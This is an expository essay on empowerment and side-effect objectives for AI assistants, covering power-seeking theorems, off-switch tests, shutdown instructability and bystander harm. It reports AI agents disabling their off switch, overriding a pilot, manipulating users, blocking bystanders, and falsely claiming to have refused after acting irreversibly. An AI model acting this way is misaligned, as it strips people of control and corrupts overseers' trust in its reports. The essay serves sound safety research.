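Step 4 doesn't strictly follow from the first three, because an AI could have a detailed model of other people and still lack a usable concept of their empowerment. In a comment on Cannell's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked himself how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and had no answer. He expects an AI to learn the concept from everyday examples of people helping each other, but it couldn't learn from those examples how to apply the concept in a very different future. Cannell's general answer to technical objections is that a selfish AI would face nearly all the same problems.

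Step 5 is the convergence argument itself, and the "almost" in Cannell's title refers to a limit on it. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2022) quotes Cannell's explanation that empowerment is a good stand-in only for the long-term part of what people value, beyond some reasonable cutoff. The AI would have to learn the short-term part from people, which Cannell expects to be much easier than learning their long-term values.

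### Do most goals favour more options?

Suppose a person can take a corridor to one room or a staircase to three others, and will stay for good in the room they choose. For any four different values, each way of assigning them to the four rooms represents a possible goal. The best room is upstairs in three quarters of these assignments, so the staircase is the better choice for three quarters of the goals.

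Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved theorems of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* for reinforcement learning agents, which maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, instead considers any agent that maximises the expected utility of a final outcome. The paper treats the agent's utilities as random and assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes.

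In this setting, having an option means being able to bring about a particular *lottery*, which is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Tarsney compares two sets of lotteries, here called X and Y, in four ways:

| Why X gives more power than Y | How often a random agent chooses X |
|---|---|
| X contains all of Y and more | More often than Y |
| Y lies in the interior of X, so X extends it in every direction | Almost surely always |
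| X contains a copy of Y with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least as often as Y |
| A relabelled copy of Y lies in the interior of X | More often than Y |

If X contains all of Y, the result holds because the agent can do anything with X that it could do with Y. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has objected that results like this are uninteresting, because control gained without giving anything up is useful almost by definition. The result does apply to an assistant that unlocks a door without making anyone worse off. But most actions open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney accepts that real choices will rarely, if ever, satisfy the first two conditions.

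The proof also assumes that the agent's preferences will not change and that the agent will always choose well. It therefore does not apply to the user who locked a cabinet and gave away the key for fear of giving in to temptation.

When each action closes some options, there may be no fact about which one gives more power. Tarsney proves this with an example that can be pictured as two lifts, each serving four rooms. In the *veto lift*, the person rules out one room and the lift goes to one of the other three at random. In the *request lift*, the person names a room and gets there half the time. Otherwise, the lift goes to one of the other three at random.

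| | Veto lift | Request lift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of satisfying someone who dislikes one room and is happy with the rest | 100% | 83% |
| Chance of satisfying someone who wants one particular room | 33% | 50% |
| Channel capacity | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Goal-attainment power, with each room as a goal and $\zeta = 2$ | −1.17 bits | 0 bits |

The veto lift is better for people who are easy to please, and the request lift for people who are hard to please. Channel capacity is higher for the veto lift, while goal-attainment power is higher for the request lift. If the listed goals were "anywhere but this room" instead of "this room", goal-attainment power would also be higher for the veto lift, at 2 bits compared with 1.47 for the request lift.

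Tarsney's result covers every measure that gives each situation a number, including all the ones researchers have used to train assistants. Any such measure will sometimes rank one situation above another even though, for some mix of possible goals, most agents would choose the lower-ranked one. To know which situation is better, a designer needs to know something about what people want.

The exception is an agent that could get close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would serve almost any goal better than the alternatives, unless gaining it required very large sacrifices. This exception matters more for fears about a superhuman AI than for a household assistant, which will usually choose between modest gains of different kinds.

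### From empowerment to reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers a more direct link between a person's control and how well they do. It gives what its researchers believed was the first theorem connecting the two:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment, $\beta$ is how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones, and $e$ is about 2.718. $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the goals they might have. The inequality gives a lower bound on that average. If $\beta$ is 10 and $\mathcal{E}$ is 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), average reward is at least $e/10$, or about 0.27.

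The theorem assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann model of choice and that the discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. It has two further assumptions:

- **Every goal is equally likely.** The person has a fixed budget of reward to spread over all the states of the world, and every way of spreading it has the same probability. Mathematicians call this a uniform distribution over a simplex.
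- **Every state is reachable.** Given enough time, the person could get to any state.

Guaranteeing a minimum average level of satisfaction doesn't guarantee anything to a particular person. Suppose a robot can build a lift that always reaches three of four rooms and never the fourth, or one that reaches any of the four 70% of the time. If the person is equally likely to want each room, the first lift satisfies them 75% of the time on average and the second 70%, but the first is useless to someone who wants the fourth room.

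The average also covers people with very unusual values, spread thinly across many states. With 1,000 states, the state that a typical randomly drawn person values most gets only about 0.75% of their reward budget. Someone who cares mainly about one thing, such as finishing a degree, is so rare in this population that they hardly affect the average. Choosing the uniform distribution is therefore a judgement about which goals matter.

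The guarantee also weakens at the long horizons where the theorem applies. In the earlier example of someone who presses a random lift button at every step, effective empowerment is about 0.2 bits at $\gamma = 0.9$. It falls to 0.02 at 0.99 and 0.002 at 0.999, because each press affects a smaller share of the future. The guaranteed reward therefore falls towards zero, even though the buttons work equally well at every $\gamma$.

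The proof also appears to have a gap. It needs an upper bound on how much a person's choices can reveal about their goal. The lemma gives one using the difference in value between the best and worst actions, but the proof then replaces that difference with the person's average gain over choosing at random, which is smaller.

Suppose a person chooses between two actions, one worth 1 to them and the other 0, and is equally likely to want either. At $\beta = 1$ they choose correctly 73% of the time, and their choice provides 0.11 nats of information about what they want, which is more than the maximum of 0.07 given by the proof's formula. The theorem may still be true under its own assumptions, but this step of the proof does not establish it.

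### When people close options on purpose

The clearest experimental counterexample is Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander copilot. They tried weights on the control bonus from 0.00001 to 10. Higher weights made the copilot focus more on keeping the craft stable, and when the weight was too high, it tended to override the pilot and hover. The bonus depended on how widely the craft's position could vary in the near future, and a craft that has landed stays in place.

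One reply is that the game is too short for the convergence argument to apply. In a longer, more realistic mission, a hovering craft would run out of fuel and crash, while a pilot who landed safely could go on to do other things, so a copilot that looked far enough ahead would land. This is a fair reply, but this copilot would land wherever the pilot would have the most options afterwards, which may not be between the flags.

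A longer horizon also helps with some commitments. Imagine a protester who wants to be tied to a tree for a day to stop a forest from being felled. Being unable to leave is what makes the protest effective. Suppose it raises the chance of saving the forest from 10% to 60%, but makes the protester wait until tomorrow for three other goals that they could certainly achieve today. With $\zeta = 2$, the sum inside the formula for goal-attainment power is

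$$0.1^2 + 3 = 3.01$$

if the protester stays free, and

$$0.6^2 + 3\gamma_h^2$$

if they are tied to the tree, where $\gamma_h$ is the discount for one day's delay. At $\gamma_h = 0.9$ the second sum is 2.79, so an assistant maximising power would refuse to tie the knot. At $\gamma_h = 0.99$ it is 3.30, and the assistant would help. The break-even point is about 0.94.

This works because the protester gets the other options back the next day. When a commitment is permanent, looking further ahead only adds to the options lost. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which will leave them far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. The researchers do not want an assistant to obstruct the couple for that reason.

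Cannell notes that children are usually on their parents' side and can help them live longer, so having a child may increase the parents' control in the long run. He accepts that an AI serving only a few specific people might try to stop them from having children, but expects this to be less of a problem if the AI serves humanity in general. His argument also doesn't account for why people have children, since many couples would want a child even if they were sure it would reduce their options for the rest of their lives.

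The conflict is sharpest when a terminally ill person decides, after long thought, that they want to die. On Cannell's account, a person's empowerment falls to zero as death approaches, so an assistant that maximised only their empowerment would always oppose the decision.

A defender of the objective can reply that a wish to die usually comes from suffering, and that most people would choose relief over death if they believed they could have it. This is often true, and it is a strong reason to offer treatment and support first. But the reply depends on what the person wants, whereas an empowerment objective would oppose their decision to die even if no relief were possible. Several countries allow assisted dying for some patients in that position.

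### Saving control and never spending it

In the convergence argument, control is a means to other things, so people have to use it at some point. But an assistant that maximises their control may never have a reason to let them use it.

Suppose a person's savings grow by 5% a year, and their assistant maximises the money they will have in ten years. Every $100 they spend today leaves them with $163 less at that date. A year later the assistant is still looking ten years ahead, so spending $100 costs the same, and the assistant never favours spending the money.

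Byrnes makes this objection about humanity as a whole. He uses T for the things people value for their own sake, such as friendship, beauty and fun, and P for the power they would seek to get them. An AI that maximises P helps people while they are gaining power, but its objective favours keeping that power over "cashing in" for T. An AI that always aims for people to be empowered later never aims for them to be empowered now, because they could then choose to give up their power.

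Cannell replied, in notes included in Byrnes's post, that the designer could set a date. An AI built to maximise people's empowerment in 2048 would have no reason to interfere with how they spent it in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the specific problem he had raised. But the AI would still discourage spending until 2048, and it could increase people's options on that date by taking out loans due the following year.

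Cannell's more general solution is to match the AI's discount rate to people's own and to have it learn their short-term values directly. In a comment on his original post, he admitted that favouring the short term too much would break the convergence his argument depends on. This difficulty is serious because control is useful for almost any goal only if there is enough time between gaining it and using it, and people use it all the time. Someone with a year to live who wants to see the sea gains little from a plan that would make them rich in ten years.

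### The values that diverge from control

Cannell argues that the loss would be small even over the long term. He says evolution gave people curiosity, drives for status and knowledge, and even fun because these tend to increase control. He thinks the values that differ most from empowerment are also the most likely to change as humanity changes, so locking them in could be disastrous.

Byrnes replied in a comment on the post that those are "exactly the values that determine" what kind of future people get. A good future and a terrible one might contain the same amount of power and differ only in how people use it. He accepted that values may drift but said people care a great deal about how.

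Byrnes also distinguished between two claims about evolution. One is that people want control, and have learned that status and fun help them get it. The other is that people want status and fun for their own sake, and evolution gave them those desires because acting on them tended to increase control. He thinks the second is right, since children do things for fun long before they could know that doing so will be useful. If he is right, an AI that maximises people's control would pursue something different from what they want for themselves.

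The difference between having control and having what one values may not show while making friends and learning things are the best ways to gain control. In Byrnes's main example, an AI sets up a system of automated contracts that coordinates people better than trust and friendship do. People might then have more control without feelings of friendship. An AI that maximised their control would have no reason to preserve those feelings and might have a reason to remove them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that usually goes along with something valuable tends to stop doing so once someone optimises for the measure.

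Cannell responds to Goodhart's law by arguing that empowerment is an unusually safe measure, because the best plans for nearly all goals involve gaining it. But this describes only how the plans begin. A plan for a world full of friendship and a plan for a world full of machinery may both start by acquiring resources but differ afterwards. This shared start is therefore a reason to let an AI help people gain control, as long as they can then use that control without the AI's approval.

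Cannell also argues that an AI would not remove the desire for friendship if designers gave it a conservative definition of the humanity it should empower and a model of people's short-term values. Both additions give the AI information about what people value. The division between short-term and long-term values also doesn't match the division between T and P, because friendships, children and vocations are among the most long-term things people care about.

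### Combining options with inferred goals

A *hybrid* objective rewards an assistant both for protecting a person's options and for helping with the goal they seem to have. Each part can make up for the other's weakness, because goal inference tends to be faster and empowerment more reliable, as was the case in Du and colleagues' grid.

The simplest hybrid adds a control bonus to the reward for the task, as the lander copilot did. The designer then has to decide how much the bonus should count, and the right weight depends on the horizon. Suppose landing pays 100 once and ends the flight, while hovering pays a bonus of $b$ at every step. Hovering forever is worth $b/(1-\gamma)$, so landing is better only if

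$$b < 100(1-\gamma).$$

The bonus has to be below 1 per step at $\gamma = 0.99$ and below 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.999$. If hovering can continue indefinitely, extending the horizon makes the conflict worse unless the designer also reduces the weight.

Du and colleagues could choose their weight by counting successful landings, because they knew the pilots wanted to land. A designer who doesn't know what people want can't choose the weight this way.

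The best weight also depends on the situation. When the two candidate goals were both wrong, goal inference in the grid succeeded 55% of the time if the person started in the centre, but 92% if they started in a corner. Maximising empowerment succeeded every time from either start. Protecting options therefore helped far more in the centre than in the corner, where it also took slightly longer.

Alternatively, the assistant's uncertainty can determine how much weight it gives to keeping options open. The assistant gives a probability to each goal and chooses the action with the highest expected value. Like the decision-maker in Kreps's model, it then values an option according to how likely the person is to want it. As it becomes more confident about one goal, it puts less effort into keeping options open for the others.

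This works only if the list of goals is right, so the designer should reserve some probability, $\varepsilon$, for goals that are not on it. Suppose a household robot is 90% sure that its user wants the kitchen, assuming that the user's goal is on the list. Carrying the user there is worth 10 if the robot is right and 0 otherwise. Unlocking every door is worth 8 whatever the user wants. Carrying them is better if

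$$0.9 \times 10 \times (1-\varepsilon) > 8,$$

which means that $\varepsilon$ must be below about 11%. A designer who sets it at 5% gets a robot that carries people around, and one who sets it at 15% gets a robot that unlocks doors. The robot's past mistakes are some guide to the right figure, but only for the kinds of goals that people have already had.

Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by leaving the person's actual goal out of the objective, because goals change and are hard to identify. That is a good reason for the robot not to be too confident about the goal, but it may still have useful evidence of what the goal is. A copilot that ignores a pilot's obvious descent towards the flags discards such evidence.

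Another kind of hybrid protects a person's options until they commit to something, then helps them carry it out. Recognising a commitment again requires goal inference, though a person can make this much easier by announcing what they are doing. A pilot could press a button marked "land", and the copilot would no longer have to weigh the landing against the options it would rule out. The button would be less reliable for the user with the locked cabinet, who might press "open" when tempted, which is exactly when the lock was meant to stop them.

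## Objectives that protect the options people already have

The Lunar Lander copilot hovered when the bonus for keeping the pilot's options open outweighed the reward for landing. A more modest objective rewards an AI system for doing an ordinary task and penalizes it for taking away people's options.

A robot carrying a box across a room should walk around a vase in its path, even if nobody mentioned the vase. A robot making an omelette should still break the eggs. To get both behaviours, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent this reward at each step:

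$$r - \beta\, d(s; b).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the current state, $b$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how much worse $s$ is than $b$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Walking around the vase takes only a few seconds, so a small penalty is enough to protect the vase. The reward for making the omelette is larger than the penalty for breaking eggs.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

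*Relative reachability* measures the damage by the states the agent can no longer get to. Let $R(s;x)$ be 1 if the agent can certainly get from $s$ to $x$, and 0 if it cannot get there at all. (A discount can reduce it for states that take many steps to reach.) The penalty is the average loss over all the states in the set $S$:

$$d(s; b) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(b;x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big).$$

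Suppose a robot can stand in two places in a room with one vase, which is either intact or broken. That makes four states, and the robot can reach all of them while the vase is intact. If it breaks the vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5. With two vases there are eight states, and a robot that breaks both can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.75.

In this example, the penalty for breaking $k$ vases is $1 - 2^{-k}$. Breaking the tenth vase adds only about 0.001, so a robot that has broken nine has little reason to spare it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value. This could fix the problem, but the designer would then have to know what people value.

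A simpler penalty depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state, so it reaches its maximum after the first broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues compared it with relative reachability in a grid where a robot had to push a box out of its way. Taking the short route left the box permanently stuck in a corner. On a longer route, the robot could push the box back afterwards, but it would end up on the other side of the box and so could not restore the exact starting state. The simpler penalty was the same for both routes, so the robot took the short one, but it took the longer one when the penalty was relative reachability.

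*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the list of states with a list of extra reward functions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare the most reward the agent could still earn on each function after an action $a$ with what it could earn after doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

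$R$ is the task reward, and $Q_i$ is the highest total the agent can expect on extra function $i$. Suppose there are three such functions, and each $Q_i$ is 10 after the agent does nothing. If pushing the box into the corner lowers one of these values to 4, the penalty is $\lambda \times 6/30$, or $0.2\lambda$.

The extra functions don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough to keep the robot from pushing the box into the corner. They take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together.

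The formula penalises gains as well as losses to discourage agents from disabling their off switch. An agent that expects someone to switch it off can achieve more if it disables the switch, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In the off-switch test, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while an agent penalised for both left it alone. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages changes for the better.

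Turner and colleagues ran five tests on small grids, and the full method passed all of them using a perfect model of the world. A version that learned by trial and error disabled the off switch. It compared acting with idling only one step ahead, and an agent that idles for one step can still disable the switch on the next. The penalty for disabling the switch was therefore 1 before scaling, whereas a comparison with an actual shutdown would have made it 250.

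The penalty's weight $\lambda$ can also affect whether an agent finishes its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every other attainable reward to zero and made the penalty exactly $\lambda$. The reward for finishing the task was 1, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished it.

### Choosing the baseline

Both methods need a baseline, and each of the usual choices can make a robot behave badly.

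| Baseline | What the robot compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the robot started | It stops other people from changing things |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | It undoes its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped its latest action | It ignores harm that idling would also cause |

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first problem in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot with a starting-state baseline took it off the belt.

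In another test, they rewarded a robot for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the robot had never acted, the vase would have fallen and broken. With an inaction baseline, the intact vase counted as a departure at every later step, so the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Stepwise inaction avoids both problems by penalising each change once, when the robot makes it. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking two steps after the robot puts it on a belt, the robot has to simulate what would follow from its action and from doing nothing.

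But doing nothing isn't always safe. If a self-driving car stopped steering on a winding road, it would crash and spill the passenger's coffee, so a baseline of doing nothing would not penalise the car for spilling the coffee while driving. A care robot halfway through lifting someone out of bed has the same problem. The designer could instead use "keep following the road" or "finish the lift" as the baseline, but only if they know the task.

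### What the robot can do and what people can do

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure the *agent's* abilities. This suited Turner and colleagues, who wanted a designer to be able to correct a mistaken reward function and still have an agent capable of pursuing the new one. It also protects other people in many cases, because a smashed vase is as useless to them as it is to the agent.

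Relative reachability penalizes a robot for reducing the states it can reach itself, which may differ from the states its user can reach. A robot with its own key could lock the user in a room without a penalty, because it could still reach every state it could reach before. If the robot gave the user its only screwdriver, it could be penalized for helping, because it might no longer be able to do tasks that require one.

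A designer could instead penalise any fall in one of the measures of a person's options described earlier. But Krakovna and colleagues note that a penalty on lost empowerment doesn't register when one option replaces another. If a robot in the four-button lift closed off the kitchen and opened a storeroom, the person would still have 2 bits of capacity but could no longer get to the kitchen. To protect particular options, the system has to compare them one by one.

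### Non-obstruction

Alexander Turner proposed such a comparison in 2020 and called it *non-obstruction*. For every goal $g$ in some set, it requires

$$V_g(\text{on}) \ge V_g(\text{off}),$$

where $V_g$ is how well people would do if they pursued $g$, with the AI system on or off. The people in the comparison have their real abilities, so an option they could not manage to use does not count.

Suppose a user could spend Saturday cooking for friends, visiting a sister or finishing a tax return. Assistant A orders groceries and checks the figures on the tax form. Assistant B sends the user's self-driving car to collect better ingredients and some missing tax papers, so the car may not be back in time for the visit.

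| If the user's goal is to | Assistant off | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook for friends | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| Visit the sister | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Finish the tax return | 60% | 65% | 95% |
| Average chance of success | 70% | 78% | 85% |
| Goal-attainment power ($\zeta = 2$, in bits) | 0.58 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| Non-obstructive? | – | Yes | No |

Assistant B fails because of the visit, though it does best on average and gives the user the most goal-attainment power. If the three goals are equally likely, the user would be better off with B.

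A critic of Turner's proposal objected that it permits only changes that make no goal harder to achieve, and so locks in whatever would have happened by default. Suppose that, without the AI system, people would rashly remake the world to suit lovers of 1980s hairstyles. For anyone with that goal, $V_g(\text{off})$ is very high. The system therefore must not steer people away from this outcome, even if doing so would greatly benefit every other goal. It might even have to take irreversible steps to secure the outcome before people could change their minds.

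The rule can also forbid useful advice. Suppose a user does not yet know which of two goals they have, and their current plan would achieve 100% of what is possible for the first and 40% for the second. The assistant knows a plan that would achieve 99% for the first and far more than 40% for the second. If hearing about this plan would lead the user to switch, the rule forbids the assistant from mentioning it, because the user could then achieve slightly less for the first goal.

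Turner agreed that this was a problem and suggested a margin, so that people need only do, say, 98% as well with the system on as with it off. The critic accepted that this would deal with the likely cases. The margin would allow the advice but not Assistant B, which reduces the chance of the visit by a quarter.

Turner also doubted that the default would be so lopsided, and thought a sensible comparison would use the world as it was in the early 21st century, before powerful AI systems began to change it. He meant non-obstruction to explain why people want to be able to correct an AI system, not to be a rule for the system to follow. That answers the complaint that it would make a bad rule, but a designer who wants to protect people's options still needs a rule for the system to follow.

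### The power to switch the system off

If people can switch a system off whenever it gets in their way, they can protect their own options, and the designer does not have to list them. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define the conditions under which this works. They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three requirements:

- **Obedience:** it shuts down whenever the person asks it to.
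- **Vigilance:** it makes sure that the person asks whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be better off with it shut down.
- **Caution:** shutting it down would leave the person no worse off, on average, than a neutral level that the theory sets at zero.

A system that meets all three conditions leaves the person at or above the neutral level on average. Whenever the person would expect to do better with the system off, they ask it to shut down, and it does. Otherwise, letting it continue is at least as good as shutting it down. The person's average outcome is therefore at least as good as if the system always shut down, and the caution condition guarantees that this would leave them at or above the neutral level.

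The requirements also protect the person's autonomy. Carey and Everitt prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's values and behaviour that leaves them vigilant. This result does not include caution, so a non-obstructive system can still make the person so dependent on it that they would suffer if they used their freedom to switch it off.

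Their example of a chatbot shows why predicting what someone wants isn't enough. Continuing the conversation is worth 1 to half of its users and −1 to the other half, and ending it is worth 0 to everyone. A chatbot that obeys requests to stop gives users 0.5 on average. Another chatbot manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask, which also gives them 0.5 on average. But if users came to care only about whether it obeyed, they would get −1 from it and would do better with it switched off.

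The guarantee against harm holds only on average, and it allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue if the benefit of the cure outweighed the harm the manipulation did them.

The assumptions are also demanding. The model covers only a single yes-or-no request to shut down, and it assumes the person will certainly be vigilant. Someone also has to define "shut down" for a system that runs an electricity grid or has passed its work to other agents. Most importantly, the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to what is truly good for the person, which the designer doesn't know. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, including attainable utility preservation as a route to caution.

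A system designed to expand people's options may still disobey them. For example, an objective based on goal-attainment power can let people pause the system but give it a reason to resist being destroyed.

### Options that people stop choosing

People can also lose options in practice even when every option stays open. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, simulated a person who repeatedly chose among four actions with the same average reward. Each action's value to the person drifted at random. Over 10,000 choices, the person kept choosing all four about equally often.

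The researchers then added an AI system that suggested whichever action it expected the person to value most. Each suggestion also raised the value the person placed on that action by 1/200 of the size of the random influence. The person eventually chose the same action almost every time.

Such a small nudge can matter because nudges in the same direction add up, while random changes largely cancel out. Moving a value up or down by 1 at random 10,000 times typically leaves it about 100 from where it started, and 10,000 nudges of 1/200 in the same direction move it by 50. In the simulation, each nudge also made the same suggestion more likely next time. When Mitelut and colleagues let the system see only the person's original values, the person's choices still narrowed, but by less.

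The simulation shows that this feedback can happen, but not how strongly real assistants affect what people value. The methods above can miss this feedback. A penalty on lost reachability would be zero because the person could still take all four actions.

Mitelut and colleagues propose a separate term in the objective that penalises lost options. Let $f_i$ be the value of goal $i$ to the person after the system acts, taking into account how achievable it is. The term is

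$$\sum_i U_i f_i,$$

where $U_i$ is 1 if the goal has kept or gained value and some other number, $z$, if it has lost value. They say that this could make the loss of an option outweigh any gain elsewhere.

Taken literally, the formula doesn't protect existing options. Suppose two goals are worth 10 each, and an action raises one to 25 and destroys the other. The destroyed goal contributes $z \times 0 = 0$ whatever $z$ is, so the sum rises from 20 to 25 and the system favours the action. A penalty proportional to the value *lost* would avoid this. In their simulation, Mitelut and colleagues used a simpler remedy, a hard limit on how far the system could change the value of any option. This preserved all four options, a result they call trivial.

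### Tests with language-model agents

Recent tests of side effects in language-model agents mostly check whether an agent did something its user had not authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agents took unauthorised actions, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% across the other kinds of task. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, which a test of task success alone would have missed.

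*AgentAbstain* (2026) uses paired tasks to test whether agents refrain from acting when they should. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents took an irreversible action and then falsely reported that they had refused. Skill at ordinary tasks predicted this ability poorly, which suggests that more capable models will not necessarily be better at refraining.

These results show that the problem is common, but not that a reachability penalty would solve it. Authorisation and reversibility are different standards, since an agent can undo an unauthorised calendar change but cannot unsend an email the user asked for. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that block hard-to-reverse actions, which would stop a wanted email as well as an unwanted one. In the paper's tests on requests that named an ambiguous contact, none of the trained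 agents learned to ask which person the user meant.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents, using a penalty whose weight adjusts automatically. The designer still has to supply a safe baseline action.

### Protecting compared with expanding

An objective that protects options needs a baseline, but if it checks each goal separately, it doesn't need weights for how much one goal matters compared with another. An objective that expands options can rank situations without a baseline, but it needs a rule for how much a gain on one goal offsets a loss on another. In goal-attainment power, the list of goals and the value of $\zeta$ determine that trade-off.

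Protective objectives often fail by making the system do too little. A user who asks for help and gets none will at least notice, but the failure is more serious for someone whose options are already poor. If an illness confines a person to one room, a robot that only preserves options has no reason to install a ramp, and an assistant that penalises every change may avoid installing one.

An objective of expanding options would favour the ramp. It would also favour sending the car away on the day the user wanted to visit a sister, and opening the cabinet the user had locked on purpose. The last two would count as help by the system's own measure, so neither a higher score nor a more capable system would reveal the mistake.

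A designer can combine the two by having the assistant choose whatever expands options most without reducing the user's ability to achieve any goal by more than a set margin. On Saturday, a 2% margin selects Assistant A and a 25% margin selects Assistant B. The margin limits how much the assistant can set back the user's actual goal to expand their options for other goals they might have had.

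## Whose options count: from one user to many people

A margin on the user's own goals does not protect anyone else. If the user's self-driving car parks across the neighbour's driveway, the user loses no options, but the neighbour cannot get out. The neighbour is a *bystander*, someone affected by an AI system that is not acting on their behalf. Most tests of empowerment objectives have involved one assistant and one person, so they could not have detected this kind of harm.

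### When helping one person costs another

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds and rewarded the assistant only for the user's options. In one hand-built grid, the user and the bystander each had to touch a key and then reach the same star. Both could stand on the star at once, and neither's reward depended on the other's. The assistant still moved a box into the hallway and cut the bystander off. This happened whether the researchers measured the user's options by estimated empowerment, by the variance of end states, or by two of the choice measures from Franzmeyer and colleagues.

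The assistant *disempowers* the bystander, in their definition, if the bystander has less empowerment with it than with a reference assistant:

$$J_B(\pi_A) < J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $J_B$ is the discounted total of the bystander's empowerment over time, $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference assistant's policy. In the experiments, empowerment at each moment covered the next three steps, and the reference assistant acted at random.

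Their theorem gives a condition under which the assistant disempowers the bystander. A *trade-off* is an action that raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's, such as closing a corridor that the bystander needs. Suppose each trade-off lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least $\delta$, and the trained assistant makes $n$ more of them than the reference assistant does, with later ones counting for less. Suppose also that everything else it does differently raises the bystander's empowerment by at most $g$. The assistant then disempowers the bystander if $n\delta > g$. With $n = 10$, $\delta = 0.2$ bits and $g = 1.5$ bits, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits in total.

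This is nearly true by definition, since losses that exceed the gains always leave a net loss, but it does identify the cause. A narrow corridor harms nobody until an assistant learns to close it, so two assistants in the same building can treat a bystander very differently. A designer also has to train the assistant to find out $n$ and $g$, and Yang and colleagues accept that disempowerment is hard to predict.

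The current version of their paper tests 400 randomly generated 5×5 grids, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. It compares an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment with one labelled "goal inference", though the researchers gave the second assistant the user's goal, so it had nothing to infer. The table gives the share of grids in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
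|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without a body of its own | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are between 2 and 5 percentage points. The two objectives clearly differ in the bottom two rows, but do not differ significantly in the top two.

The empowerment-maximising assistant rarely froze the bystander, although an assistant that knows the user's goal has a use for freezing, since a bystander who cannot move cannot get in the user's way. Yang and colleagues suggest a reason, which they did not test separately. The empowerment-maximising assistant estimates the user's empowerment by simulating futures in which the bystander moves at random, so it already expects the bystander to move around. If so, the bystander is safer only because the assistant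 predicts people crudely, and a better model of where the bystander is heading might give the assistant a reason to freeze them.

More capable assistants sometimes did less harm. With the empowerment objective, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box instead of only those beside it. It probably had more ways to help the user without blocking anyone, and it no longer had a body that could get in people's way.

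In one of the worst grids, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it until the user headed that way. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because the user's goal never appeared there.

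That last case counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is a random assistant, which can move any box and will sooner or later free the bystander by accident. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander has lost nothing. Some rates in the table would therefore be lower if the baseline were an inactive assistant, and others might be higher, since a random assistant also blocks people by accident.

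The percentages don't show how often a robot in a home or hospital would harm a bystander. The program that generated the grids started each user where boxes could trap them and placed the remaining boxes away from the bystander's path. The user therefore needed help, and the bystander usually had options to lose. But as in the grids, a robot in other settings could harm a bystander without malice or any conflict between the two people's goals.

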